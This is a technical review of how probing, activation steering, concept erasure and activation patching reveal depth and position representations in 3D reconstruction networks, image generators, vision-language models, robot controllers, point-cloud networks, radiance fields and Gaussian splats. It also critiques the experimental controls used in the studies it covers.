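Internet photo collections of a place often include some photographs of other places. Han, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, found that VGGT's activations distinguish these from the useful ones, although it was not trained to do so. They chose one photograph of a scene and measured, at every layer, the attention from it to each of the others and the similarity of their features. The gap between related and unrelated photographs grew with depth and was largest at the last layer.

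VGGT nevertheless makes poor use of this distinction. Han and colleagues mixed 30 photographs of a landmark with 10, 30 or 50 from other scenes. VGGT's error in camera position was 0.307 with 10 unrelated photographs, 0.361 with 30 and 0.383 with 50. When they removed photographs whose last-layer features fell below a fixed similarity threshold and ran VGGT again, the error stayed between 0.264 and 0.266. Filtering by the features of VGGT's DINOv2 encoder instead left the error unchanged, so the useful signal probably arises in the multi-view layers.

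Unrelated photographs affected VGGT's depth estimates less than its pose estimates. On the ETH3D dataset, its relative depth error was 0.043 with the fewest unrelated photographs and 0.040 with the most, while its error in camera position rose from 0.86 to 1.02. Filtering still lowered the depth error to about 0.03.

Han and colleagues describe the last layer as a gate that rejects unrelated photographs. Their fix doesn't test this, because it removes whole photographs from the input instead of changing anything inside the network. If the last layer does reject unrelated photographs, it may do so too late, after their tokens have mixed with the others for 23 layers. That would explain why the output still suffers even though the activations distinguish the photographs so clearly.

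Other observations point to different layers. The system in *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* (2026) builds 3D maps from video and uses attention in VGGT's layer 22 to check whether two images overlap, because the adjacent layers show no such clear pattern. Han and colleagues found that layer 23 pays more attention to unrelated photographs and layer 24 less. If *VGGT-SLAM 2.0* numbers layers from 0, its layer 22 is Han and colleagues' layer 23, and the two findings are hard to reconcile.

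Blocking all attention to the unrelated photographs could show which layers matter. The experimenter would block it from a chosen layer onwards within a single run, then repeat the run for each starting layer. If blocking only the last few layers restored the poses, rejecting the unrelated photographs late would be enough. If blocking had to start around layer 10, those photographs must interfere while the network is matching points.

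## Changing depth and position directions inside image generators and vision-language models

In image generators and vision-language models, researchers have often changed a single property, such as an object's depth or position, by moving activations along one direction. This is more selective than removing an attention head from a reconstruction network, which removes everything the head carries. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from a difference between averages, such as the average activation for far objects minus the average for near ones.

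### Shifting, erasing and the random control

For an activation *h* and a direction *u* of length 1, there are two basic ways to change the reading, u·h:

shift: h′ = h + αu

erase: h′ = h + (m − u·h)u

Here α is the strength of the shift and *m* is the average reading over many inputs. Suppose *h* is (1, 2) and *u* is (0.6, 0.8), so the reading is 2.2. A shift of strength 1.5 changes *h* to (1.9, 3.2) and raises the reading to 3.7. If *m* is 1.0, erasing changes the original *h* to (0.28, 1.04) and gives it a reading of 1.0, as it does for every other input.

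Shifting activations along a property's direction tests whether later layers can respond to the property, while erasing the direction tests whether they rely on it in ordinary runs. The results can differ because a depth signal might have no effect on later layers at its usual strength but affect them when it is several times stronger.

Any large change to an activation can alter the output, so the usual control is a shift of equal length in a random direction. In an activation of 768 numbers, a random direction is almost perpendicular to *u*, and a random shift of 1.5 typically changes the reading by only about 0.05. If the random shift changes the output as often as the real shift does, the experiment gives no evidence about the property. A stricter control is a shift along the direction for a different property, such as left-right position when the experiment is about height. Even if the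 real shift changes the output more often than both controls, the network may not normally use that direction, as in the subspace illusion.

Probing and averaging can also give different directions. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, the depth and the depth plus something unrelated. A probe can read depth from the first number alone, so its weights point along (1, 0). Both numbers rise equally with depth, so the difference between the average activations for far and near objects points along (1, 1). Shifting an activation along (1, 1) therefore matches a real increase in depth, while shifting it along (1, 0) changes the first number without the corresponding change in the second.

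### Amnesic probing and LEACE

The same example shows why erasing a probe's direction once may not be enough. If the activation is (2, 2.5), removing the probe's direction gives (0, 2.5), and a new probe can still read depth from the second number. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the removal. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used, and trained another, until no classifier did better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how much the network's performance dropped.

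They tested the language model BERT on reproducing words that it could see, which it did correctly 94% of the time before any erasure. As a control, they removed equally many random directions:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after erasing | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
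| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes can read both part of speech and the start of a phrase from BERT, but its output layer evidently uses only part of speech. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. The result for grammatical relations is less informative because erasing them removed 738 of 768 directions, and the random control shows that removing that many destroys nearly everything.

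*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated removal with an exact formula. It rests on a proof that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every class. For a continuous quantity such as depth, the corresponding condition is that no number in the activation has any covariance with depth. LEACE meets the condition with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a single quantity, the formula reduces to

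h′ = h − c (ŷ − ȳ) / Var(ŷ)

where ŷ is the prediction of an unpenalised linear regression, ȳ is its mean, and *c* contains the covariance of each number in *h* with ŷ. Applied to (2, 2.5), it gives (0, 0.5), which removes depth from both numbers and leaves the unrelated part. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of erasing a concept by steering is a special case of LEACE, in which the activation's numbers are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1.

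Despite this guarantee, a nonlinear layer may still recover the property, so *LEACE* also proposes erasing it at every layer in turn. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score may rank examples better than chance. For instance, near objects could have readings of −1, −1 and 2 and far objects readings of 0, 0 and 0. Both averages are 0, but a near object has a lower reading than a far one two times out of three.

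Erasing depth also erases whatever correlates with it, which is a more serious problem for spatial work. The toy depth network computes its output from slot two, which holds height in the image, and doesn't use the true depth in slot one. Height and depth are strongly related in ordinary photographs, so LEACE would remove most of the variation in slot two as well, and the network would give nearly every object the same depth. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network had been using slot one. Fitting the eraser on scenes where height and depth are unrelated avoids this.

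### Moving the depth map inside Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, an early demonstration in an image generator, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used shifts. They generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1 and kept 617 after removing distorted, offensive or depthless ones. The depth estimator MiDaS labelled the images with relative inverse depths, not metres. Chen and colleagues used 246 of the images to train a separate linear probe for each of 16 self-attention layers at each of 15 denoising steps.

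On the other 371 images, the probes' average error at the last step was 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the best probe on a network with random weights. Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, when the picture still looks like noise. In one example, a probe found the layout of a hotel room at step 5, while MiDaS failed on the partly denoised picture until step 11. That comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on activations from noisy steps and MiDaS was not trained on partly denoised pictures.

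To test whether the network uses this information, Chen and colleagues took each image's depth map and moved it 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They then adjusted the activations in all self-attention layers during the first three steps until the probes predicted the moved map, and let the network finish the picture with the same prompt and starting noise. Over 1,855 attempts, the median error between the intended map and the new picture's depth was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture's depth.

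The 1.02 baseline was measured without any intervention, rather than with a random shift of equal size. A shift that only damaged the picture and left its depth map nearly flat might also bring that map closer to the intended one. The improvement is probably too large to be explained this way, since probes on the random network, which could recover little about the scene, still had an error of 0.95. Measuring the effect of random shifts would show whether damage explains the improvement.

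The edit also doesn't follow the probe's direction exactly, because Chen and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, which rescales each number in the update separately. With a linear probe, plain gradient descent would move each activation along the probe's weights. Moving a whole depth map also mostly changes where things are in the image, not how far away they are. In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues inserted a second copy of an object into the map at increasing depths. The new object appeared farther away or more blurred, but they edited these maps by hand and report only examples.

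*D-Scope* (2026) shifts only one chosen object's tokens at every denoising step, keeping the prompt and starting noise fixed. It takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe activations as sums of a few directions. Applying a depth direction this way could test whether one object moves back while the rest of the room stays in place. *StitchEdit* (2026) trains a small adapter to read depth from an image editor's activations, then measures how compatible training for editing is with reading depth at each layer. Compatibility is nearly perfect in early layers and negative in late ones, which suggests that early layers are the safer place to combine the two.

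*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) tests whether models that receive no camera information represent viewing direction. Its probe predicts activations from the viewing direction, rather than the reverse, using two directions in activation space that all scenes share. This is a stricter test than an ordinary probe, which can use a different cue in each kind of scene.

### Swapping activations between mirrored images

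Vision-language models allow a cleaner experiment, because mirroring a photograph reverses left and right but leaves most other things unchanged. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about a photograph and its mirror image, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat. They then replaced activations in the original run with those from the mirrored run, one layer at a time. This is true activation patching, with the two images as the matched pair. They measured the effect with a recovery score based on the probability of the correct answer, where 0 corresponds to the original run and 1 to the mirrored run.

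Swapping all the image tokens changed the answer in early layers but not in later ones. Swapping all the text tokens showed the opposite pattern. Swapping only the words that name the objects, such as "dog", changed the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers. Information about position therefore seems to pass from the image tokens to the text in the middle of the network, partly through the objects' names.

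As a control, Kang and colleagues swapped activations between a photograph and a recoloured copy instead of a mirrored one. The scores ranged from about −20 to 20, which they describe as noise. This control is weaker than it looks because recolouring hardly changes the answer to a left-or-right question, and recovery scores are unreliable when the gap between the two runs is that small. Raw changes in probability would be easier to interpret. In a better control, they swapped activations between the same mirrored photographs at an equal number of words that don't name objects, which had much less effect.

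### Spatial IDs

Kang and colleagues then extracted the position signal itself. They placed rendered objects in the cells of a 4 × 4 grid over random backgrounds and recorded the activation at each object's name. For each object, they subtracted its average activation over all the cells, which removes what "dog" has in common wherever the dog is. Averaging the remainder over many objects gives a *spatial ID* for each cell:

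ID(cell) = average over objects of [activation(object, cell) − mean activation(object)]

In the middle layers, the IDs for the 16 cells form a rough grid. Kang and colleagues suggest that the IDs arise when attention copies information from an object's image patch to the object's name, because it also copies the code that marks the patch's position.

To steer an answer, they added the ID for one cell to an object's name and subtracted the ID for the mirrored cell. Across eleven models, this reversed a median of about 64% of left-or-right answers, compared with 29.5% for noise. An answer counted as reversed if the less likely of the two options became the more likely one. In LLaVA, horizontal shifts had no effect on answers about above and below, so the effect isn't just general disruption.

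The noise result is high because the shifts are very large. Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the activation it changes, and argue that subtracting the opposite ID brings the length back down. But IDs are deviations from an average, so those for opposite cells should point in roughly opposite directions, and subtracting one should lengthen the total shift. Kang and colleagues also report results for the three layers where steering worked best and compare them with noise at the same layers, which may widen the gap between steering and noise.

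The signal also extends beyond the objects' names. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding IDs to an object's name reversed 81% of answers, and adding them to the words "left" and "right" in the question reversed 48%. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, the figures were 46% and 26%.

### When position affects the answer

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (Wang and Xu, 2026) used similar directions to test at which layers position affects the answer. Ten models were asked which quadrant of a picture, labelled A to D, contains an object. Wang and Xu subtracted the average activation for the right quadrant from the average for a wrong one, and added five times the difference to the activation at the object's name. The score is the share of answers that switch to the wrong quadrant, minus the share that switch after a random shift of equal length.

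When the models had to answer with a single letter, shifts in the first eight or so layers had almost no effect. The effect peaked around layers 8 to 16 in the smaller models and 20 to 32 in the larger ones. The highest peak was 0.325, at layer 12 of Janus-Pro-7B, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 0.156 at layer 16. Two controls stayed close to zero in every model tested. Shifting along the wrong axis scored between −0.018 and 0.031, and shifting a word that doesn't name the object scored between −0.017 and 0.006.

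Wang and Xu conclude that models encode position early but use it only in middle and deep layers. The evidence for late use is good, but they rely on Kang and colleagues for the evidence of early encoding and don't probe for it again. Shifts in early layers may instead have no effect because the object's name hasn't yet received information from the picture. In that case, the averages for the four quadrants differ only by chance, and shifting along that difference should do nothing. Kang and colleagues' own swaps at object names had an effect only in middle layers, which fits this simpler explanation. A probe at each layer, tested on new pictures, would show whether position is there before it affects the answer.

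A shift can change the scores for the four letters without changing what the model writes. When the prompt asked Janus to describe the object's location before answering, the effect on the letter scores rose to 0.403, the largest in the study, but the accuracy of the written answers didn't change. In the nine other models, shifts towards wrong quadrants lowered written accuracy by 8 to 21 points when the prompt asked only for a letter. Wang and Xu suggest that Janus generates text through a pathway that shifts along these directions don't affect.

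The position where the letters are scored could explain part of the Janus result. The scores compare the four letters at the first position after the prompt, where a model asked for a description would normally begin with a different word. However, Janus's written accuracy also stayed the same when the prompt asked for only a letter, so the scoring position can't be the whole explanation.

The opposite mismatch occurred when the prompt said "Let's think step by step". The effect of the shifts on the first letter scores fell below 0.01 in eight of the ten models, but the shifts still lowered written accuracy by 13 to 16 points in three of them. When Wang and Xu measured the scores at the point where a model writes its letter, the shift raised the score of the wrong quadrant in all three models tested. Reasoning in words may therefore only delay the effect of the position signal, although measurements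 at the first position alone would suggest that it blocks the signal.

### Two sources of position

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traced the source of the position signal at an object's name, using pictures of three coloured squares in a row. A typical question asks for the colour of the square to the left of the middle one.

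The first experiment patched in the last prompt token's activations from a run with different colours and a different question. Suppose the original picture has a red square on the left and a blue one on the right, and the correct answer is red. In the other run, the correct answer is black, the colour of the right square. If the patch carries a colour, the model should answer "black", but if it carries a position, the model should answer "blue". In Qwen2-VL-7B, patches up to layer 19 did not change the answer. Patches at layers 20 to 22 produced "blue", and later ones produced "black". The model apparently identifies which square the question refers to before it retrieves the colour.

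Cui and colleagues then swapped position information between the left and right squares' image tokens, using a second picture that kept the colours the same. Replacing only the tokens on the squares didn't reliably change the answer. Also replacing the strips of background above and below the squares reversed it, from the language model's input up to about layer 24. The vision encoder therefore spreads an object's position over the surrounding background, and the language model uses it from there. Linear probes trained on the squares found the same background strips. If depth estimators also spread information this way, patching only an object's own tokens could miss a real effect.

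The language model has a second, weaker source of position information. To remove the vision encoder's position signal, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's tokens with those of a lone square of the same colour in the middle of a picture, and the background tokens with those from an empty picture. Accuracy fell but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. With the signal removed, patching the squares' tokens alone at layers 11 to 20 did reverse answers. The language model can evidently work out the order of the squares itself, much as backup heads compensate for missing ones.

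On ordinary photographs, adding the position probes' directions to every image token corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4B's mistakes and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence that the mechanism also works in natural scenes. But every image token receives the same vector, so the vector can't indicate which object is on the left. Directions from a left-or-right probe also corrected 33% of mistakes about above and below, compared with 35% for directions from an above-or-below probe. They see this as a sign of a shared code for order. Another possible explanation is that the shift makes the model rely more on the picture in general. Testing the shift on questions about colour or number would help to distinguish the two explanations.

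### Height mistaken for depth

If spatial IDs are positions in a flat grid, they have no separate axis for depth. Kang and colleagues steered LLaVA-1.5-7B with IDs that differed only in height. IDs for higher positions made "above" more likely and "below" less likely, as expected. They also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely, so the same vectors affected answers about both height and depth.

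The sign of the link between height and depth in LLaVA is surprising, because things higher in a photograph are usually farther away. *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that three other families of models tend to treat "above" as "far", as expected. Kang and colleagues' text and figure caption are also inconsistent about whether the activation for "above" is close to the one for "front" or "behind". The evidence that height and depth are entangled is therefore stronger than the evidence for the sign in LLaVA.

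Min and colleagues measured how an object's height affects answers about depth, using a rendered tunnel in which objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling at any depth. The base version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.776 when the farther object was higher and 0.360 when it was lower. More training on spatial questions didn't reliably help. On depth questions from one benchmark of real photographs, training on 2 million examples raised the same model's accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9% when height was a correct cue, but lowered it from 32.6% to 24.0% when height was misleading.

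An intervention on position codes, which mark each image patch's row and column, shows that the height cue enters mainly in the vision encoder. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) reversed the row codes in the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing the picture's content. This changed 43.9% of depth answers, although answers based on real depth should have stayed the same. Reversing the column codes changed 19.7%, and reversing the row codes in the language model changed only 6.1%. However, when the row codes were scrambled, the model's answers matched those for an actual upside-down picture at least as often as when the codes were reversed. The model therefore needs intact row codes to use the height cue, but it doesn't simply treat reversed codes as new heights.

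Zou and Marttinen tried to correct such mistakes by strengthening depth itself. They fitted their depth direction for rendered scenes on pictures where neither height nor apparent size predicts which object is closer, which is the precaution that erasure also needs. For each new picture, they used the direction to read which of two objects is closer. They then shifted that object's tokens along the direction and the other object's tokens the opposite way. The shift used no correct answers from the test pictures. These are the accuracies where height was misleading:

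| Model | Rendered, before | Rendered, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4% | 47.0% | 46.5% | 61.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2% | 32.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0% | 37.6% | 39.6% | 38.2% |

In the first two models, later layers can clearly respond to the depth direction. In the last two, a linear probe can also read depth, but strengthening the probe's direction has little effect, perhaps because later layers use a different direction for depth.

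Even the large improvements don't show that depth influences answers at its usual strength. The readout in Qwen3-VL-8B is almost always right on these rendered scenes, so the shift in effect marks the correct object for the model. Erasing the direction would better test whether the model ordinarily uses it. If that lowered accuracy on pictures where height is uninformative, and erasing a random direction did not, the model must normally rely on depth to some extent.

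### Robot-control models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* applied activation patching to two robot-control networks, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. It changed only the written instruction, for example from "the left plate" to "the right plate", and kept the camera images the same. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how these networks process direction words, not how they represent the scene.

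In GR00T, reversing direction words had some of the largest effects of any change to the instruction, but hardly changed the overall pattern of activations. The effects were mainly at layers 3, 5 and 7 of the 32 layers that generate movements. A small change in activations can evidently have a large effect on movement, so comparing activations for similarity is a poor way to find the important layers. The effects were estimated from gradients, and such estimates agreed closely with exact patching in GR00T (a correlation of 0.946), though not in π0.5.

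The study scores movements only against those recorded for the original instruction, so it can show that a direction word influences the robot but not that the robot would reach for the correct plate. To test spatial understanding, an experimenter could keep the instruction fixed, swap activations between two scenes in which the same plate stands to the left or right of the gripper, and measure the sideways part of the predicted movement. If the patched run moved towards the plate's position in the other scene, the swapped activations would contain that position in a form the controller uses.

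## Point clouds, radiance fields and Gaussian splats

An image network divides every photograph into the same grid of image patches, so token 50 covers the same part of the picture in every run. Networks that take 3D points have no such grid. Radiance fields and Gaussian splats store the scene in the model itself, so it is less clear what to probe or patch.

### How a point-cloud network works

A point cloud is a list of 3D points on the surfaces of an object or scene, for example from a laser scanner. The order of the list carries no meaning, and *PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) gives the same answer for any order. It applies one small network *h* to each point separately, turning its coordinates into *K* numbers, and keeps the largest value of each number over all the points:

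pooled vector = max over points of h(point)

Another small network classifies the object from the pooled vector. With 1,024 points and *K* = 1,024, this method reached 87.1% accuracy on ModelNet40, a set of computer models of objects in 40 categories. A network that took the points as a sorted list reached 45.0%. Sorting doesn't solve the problem, because moving a point slightly can move it far along the list.

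Max-pooling affects what patching can find. Here are invented activations for three points on a chair:

| Point | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Back | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Leg | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Pooled vector | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Removing the leg point does not change the pooled output. Lowering the seat's feature 1 to 0.1 lowers the pooled value only to 0.7, because the leg now supplies the maximum. Patching one point therefore measures how far its value exceeds the next-highest value, rather than its full contribution. Backup heads in language models similarly hide the effect of removing a name mover head.

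Qi and colleagues call the points that supply a maximum *critical points*, and prove that there are at most *K* of them. With 1,024 points and *K* = 1,024, this limit allows every point to be critical. But removing half of the points lowered accuracy by only 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points, so most individual points probably matter little.

In the basic version of PointNet, a point's activation before pooling depends only on its own coordinates. Patching that activation has the same effect as moving the point in the input, so patching can reveal something new only from the pooling step onwards. The full version computes a matrix from the whole cloud and applies it to every point, so each activation also depends on the other points.

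### Which point corresponds to which

Row 500 of one point cloud may lie on a chair's leg and row 500 of another on its seat, so an experimenter can't swap activations between them row by row.

One remedy is to align the two shapes and pair each point with the nearest point in the other cloud. This works for the seats of two chairs, but if only one chair has armrests, the armrest points have no counterparts. Paired points also differ slightly in position, and the patch transfers that difference. Swapping activations between two random point samples of the same chair shows how much of an effect comes from imperfect matches.

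PointNet's pooled vector can be patched without matching points between runs, because each entry means the same thing in every run. But the classifier's output depends on the input only through this vector, so replacing all of it gives a recovery score of 1 whatever the network has learned. Replacing single entries or directions is more informative. Replacing the whole vector is also informative in the version of PointNet that labels every point, because that version joins the pooled vector to each point's own activation. Qi and colleagues report that this version can also predict surface normals. A single point's coordinates don't determine a normal, so patching the pooled vector would test how the network uses the rest of the shape.

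Sampling one cloud and deforming it gives the cleanest matched pair. If the experimenter tilts the back of a chair by 30°, every point keeps its row in the input array. However, this only allows changes that a deformation can produce, and stretching a surface also spreads its points out. Normalisation can also introduce unwanted differences, because many networks expect a cloud centred on its mean and scaled to fit a unit ball. If 40% of the points move forward by 0.2, the mean moves by 0.08, and centring then shifts the points on the untouched legs as well. Using the original cloud's centre and scale for both versions prevents this.

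### Sampling and grouping

Deforming a cloud preserves the identity of its points, but later layers often work on groups of points. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that applies a small PointNet to local neighbourhoods, then to neighbourhoods of neighbourhoods. One version picks 512 centres from the cloud, gathers the points within a radius of 0.2 of each, and computes one vector per group. It then repeats this with 128 centres and a radius of 0.4.

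The centres come from *farthest point sampling*, which repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. The result depends on the random starting point. Across ten random seeds, Qi and colleagues found a deviation of only 2.1% in the features of the whole shape and 0.17% in accuracy. Patching can still go wrong, because group 37 can be on the leg in one run and on the seat in the next, even for the same cloud. Deforming the chair also changes the distances and therefore the centres, even with a fixed seed.

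*Point Transformer V3* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) instead orders points along a curve that winds through space, then cuts the sequence into blocks of, for example, 1,024 points that attend to each other. If a point moves into a neighboring block, another has to move out to make room, so a change to the chair's back can alter which points a leg point attends to. The network uses four such curves and shuffles their order at random.

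The remedy for both designs is to record the centres, groups and curve order in the clean run and reuse them in the corrupted and patched runs. The deformed chair then gets groups that the network wouldn't have computed for it, so a useful check is that its unpatched output stays about the same with the forced groups as with its own.

### What to probe for

If a point cloud is in the camera's coordinate frame, depth is one of the input coordinates, so a linear probe on the input predicts it perfectly. A depth probe on a later layer then tests only whether the network has kept that coordinate.

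Coordinates can also dominate what a network learns. *Sonata* (Wu, DeTone and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *geometric shortcut*. Point-cloud layers use coordinates to decide which points are neighbours, so the network still has access to geometry when colour or other features are hidden during training. For example, in one earlier encoder, the activation at a point on a sofa's arm resembled the activations on all surfaces facing the same way, and in another it resembled the activations at the same height.

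Sonata's training makes this shortcut harder, partly by comparing activations at coarser scales, where exact positions matter less. Wu and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the category of each point, such as floor or chair, in scanned rooms. For each category, the score divides the points that the prediction and label share by the points in either, and then averages over categories:

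| Frozen features | Score |
|---|---|
| PointContrast | 5.6% |
| Masked Scene Contrast | 21.8% |
| DINOv2, projected from photographs onto the points | 63.1% |
| Sonata | 72.5% |
| Sonata and DINOv2 together | 76.4% |

Surface normals are a better probing target than depth, because a single point's coordinates don't determine its normal. But fitting a plane to a few neighbouring points takes little computation and gives a good estimate, so a probe may do well even on an untrained network that groups neighbours. Some networks, including one version of PointNet++, also receive normals as input.

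Identifying parts, such as a chair's legs or seat, requires more of the network. But chair legs are usually at the bottom, so a probe could often identify them by height alone, and the test should include chairs lying on their sides. A probe for particular objects can also rely on position, because coordinates alone distinguish two identical chairs in one scan. A better test is whether the probe recognises the same chair in another scan after someone has rearranged the furniture.

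Researchers in this field often use linear probes to predict categories. *MS-Point* (2026) trains a linear classifier on a frozen encoder's summary of each object. *PT³* (2026) fits the same ridge regression to features from seven frozen encoders to recognise human actions from radar points. The probe's input is a single summary vector for Point-BERT and token or point features for most of the others, so the scores may partly reflect how well the input was chosen for each encoder.

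### Interventions on point clouds

No published study seems to have swapped activations between matched point clouds. Most explanation methods rank the input points by importance. *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (2024) scores points by their activations just before pooling, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations* (2022) uses gradients. In *Interpreting Hidden Semantics in the Intermediate Layers of 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trace a prediction back through each layer of PointNet++. They find that earlier layers focus on surfaces such as a table top, and later ones on parts such as a chair leg. These methods analyze a single run and don't test what happens when an activation is replaced with one from another object.

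*InfoCons* comes closer to an intervention. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a small network to choose a weight *m* between 0 and 1 for each point, and replace the point's activation *z* with

m × z + (1 − m) × noise

The noise has the same mean and variance as the activations. Training keeps the prediction accurate while letting through as little information as possible, so the points with high weights are those the classifier needs most. Like causal tracing, this method may produce activations that no real object would produce.

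Li and colleagues also show why deleting points is a poor substitute for a matched swap. When all 1,024 points lie at the origin, PointNet classifies them as a guitar with 99.2% certainty. An ablation that moves unwanted points to the origin may therefore add evidence for "guitar" as well as removing evidence for "chair".

The work closest to patching studies Dora-VAE, which compresses a point cloud into as many as 4,096 vectors, each tied to one sampled point, and rebuilds the shape from them. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder to describe each vector with about 8 of 512 features. Most features marked regions along one axis, often in stripes. They then removed features in steps of 5%, in 848,000 separate tests on 53,000 objects. The reconstruction error typically changed little at first, then rose quickly and levelled off.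 When one feature disappeared, pieces of the shape vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding there.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the network stores position as a set of on-off states. Removing the features shows that the decoder depends on them, but two parts of the design could favour the on-off conclusion. Dora-VAE receives coordinates through a positional encoding, which may already produce stripes. Its decoder also predicts whether each location is occupied, and that output can switch abruptly even when the underlying feature changes smoothly.

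In one example, replacing one position feature with an equal amount of another moved pieces of the object to the new region with their shape intact. This change was targeted, but the new feature's strength came from the same object. A patching experiment would take that strength from a deformed copy of the object and check whether the pieces moved to their positions in that copy.

### Radiance fields

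A *neural radiance field* (NeRF) is a network that takes a 3D position and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. To render a pixel, a program queries the network at many positions along the line of sight and combines the results. In the original method, researchers train a new network for each scene, so the weights encode the scene, and the input specifies only a position and a viewing direction.

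Swapping activations between two scenes then means swapping them between two networks, whose hidden units may not correspond. Suppose network A has two hidden units with activations (3, 1) and output weights (2, 5), so its output is 6 + 5 = 11. Network B has the same units in the opposite order, with activations (1, 3) and weights (5, 2), and also outputs 11. Copying A's first activation into B gives activations (3, 3) and an output of 15 + 6 = 21. The patch changes the output even though both networks compute the same function. Networks trained on different scenes may differ in much more than the order of their units, so reordering the units may not be enough to match them.

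Patching within one NeRF is still possible. For example, an experimenter could query the same spot on a shiny table from two directions and swap activations between the two queries, one layer at a time, to find the layer where the viewing direction begins to affect the colour. An experimenter could also train a probe, but it would apply only to that network and its scene.

Other networks predict a field from photographs and use the same weights for every scene. According to the overview in *PointSplat* (Tran and Košecká, 2026), pixelNeRF works this way. Such a network makes the experiment with the near and far ball possible. The experimenter can query the same position and direction in both runs, so the queries already match. They can then swap activations there and measure the predicted density. If the renderer picks positions along each line of sight at random, every run needs to use the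 same positions.

### Gaussian splats

*3D Gaussian splatting* represents a scene as a list of soft, coloured ellipsoids, often millions of them. In the common version that Tran and Košecká describe, each ellipsoid has 59 numbers: three for position, three for size, four for rotation, one for opacity and 48 for colour that varies with viewing direction. An optimiser fits these numbers to photographs of one scene, and a fixed formula is used to compute images from the fitted numbers.

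A fitted Gaussian splat scene has no hidden layers, so it has no activations to patch. Moving one of its ellipsoids just edits the scene. The network to study is one that predicts or processes splats with the same weights for every scene.

*SparseSplat* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) starts from photographs with known camera poses. A frozen network computes a depth map and features for each photograph. The method then picks pixels at random, more often from detailed areas, and uses the depth map to place each one in 3D as an anchor point. For each anchor, a small attention network takes the nearest anchors as input and outputs the size, rotation, opacity and colour of an ellipsoid. On the DL3DV scenes, *SparseSplat* used about 150,000 ellipsoids, compared with 688,000 for an earlier method that predicts one per pixel.

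In this design, the ellipsoids' centres come from the frozen network's depth map, so patching the attention network can't move them, and any patching test of depth has to be done in the frozen network. Probing the attention network for depth or surface normals would also be uninformative, because it receives coordinates, normals and viewing rays as input.

Random selection can also pick different pixels in the two ball scenes. Reusing the random seed prevents this in view 1, because that photograph is identical in both scenes, but not always in view 2, where the ball covers different pixels. Storing the selected pixels and using them in every run solves the problem, although some will show the ball in one scene and the wall in the other.

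PointSplat instead takes a scene that someone has already fitted, discards the less useful ellipsoids, and refines the rest with a point transformer. An experimenter can create an unusually well-matched pair by copying the fitted scene and moving only the ball's ellipsoids, which keeps every ellipsoid in the same row. The method ranks ellipsoids by opacity and volume, so moving the ball doesn't change which ones it keeps. Doubling the ball's radius multiplies the volume of its ellipsoids by eight, which can displace others from the selection, so the experimenter should then reuse the original selection.

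### Explaining a classifier of splats

*XSPLAIN* (Galus, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) explains a network that classifies the object in a fitted splat scene using each ellipsoid's position, size, rotation and opacity, but not its colour. A PointNet-style network computes a vector for each ellipsoid, max-pools these vectors within each cell of a 7 × 7 × 7 grid, averages the 343 cells, and applies a linear classifier.

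XSPLAIN freezes the network and learns a rotation of the vectors' 256 features that makes each feature stand out in its most active cell. It applies the inverse rotation to the classifier's weights, so the predictions stay the same. An explanation shows the cells that contributed most, next to regions of training objects that activate the same features.

In a study with 51 people, participants chose XSPLAIN's explanation as the best of three 48.4% of the time. This measures how convincing the explanations are, not whether they are correct. In a more relevant deletion test, masking the five most active cells lowered accuracy by 6.82% on a set of toys and 6.13% on another dataset. To judge these drops, one needs to compare them with the drop from masking five other cells that contain as many ellipsoids.

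The deletion test is an ablation and does not swap parts between objects. Patching would be easy, though, because the grid gives every object the same 343 cells. Replacing a sedan's roof cells with an SUV's would test whether the roof determines which of the two categories the network predicts.

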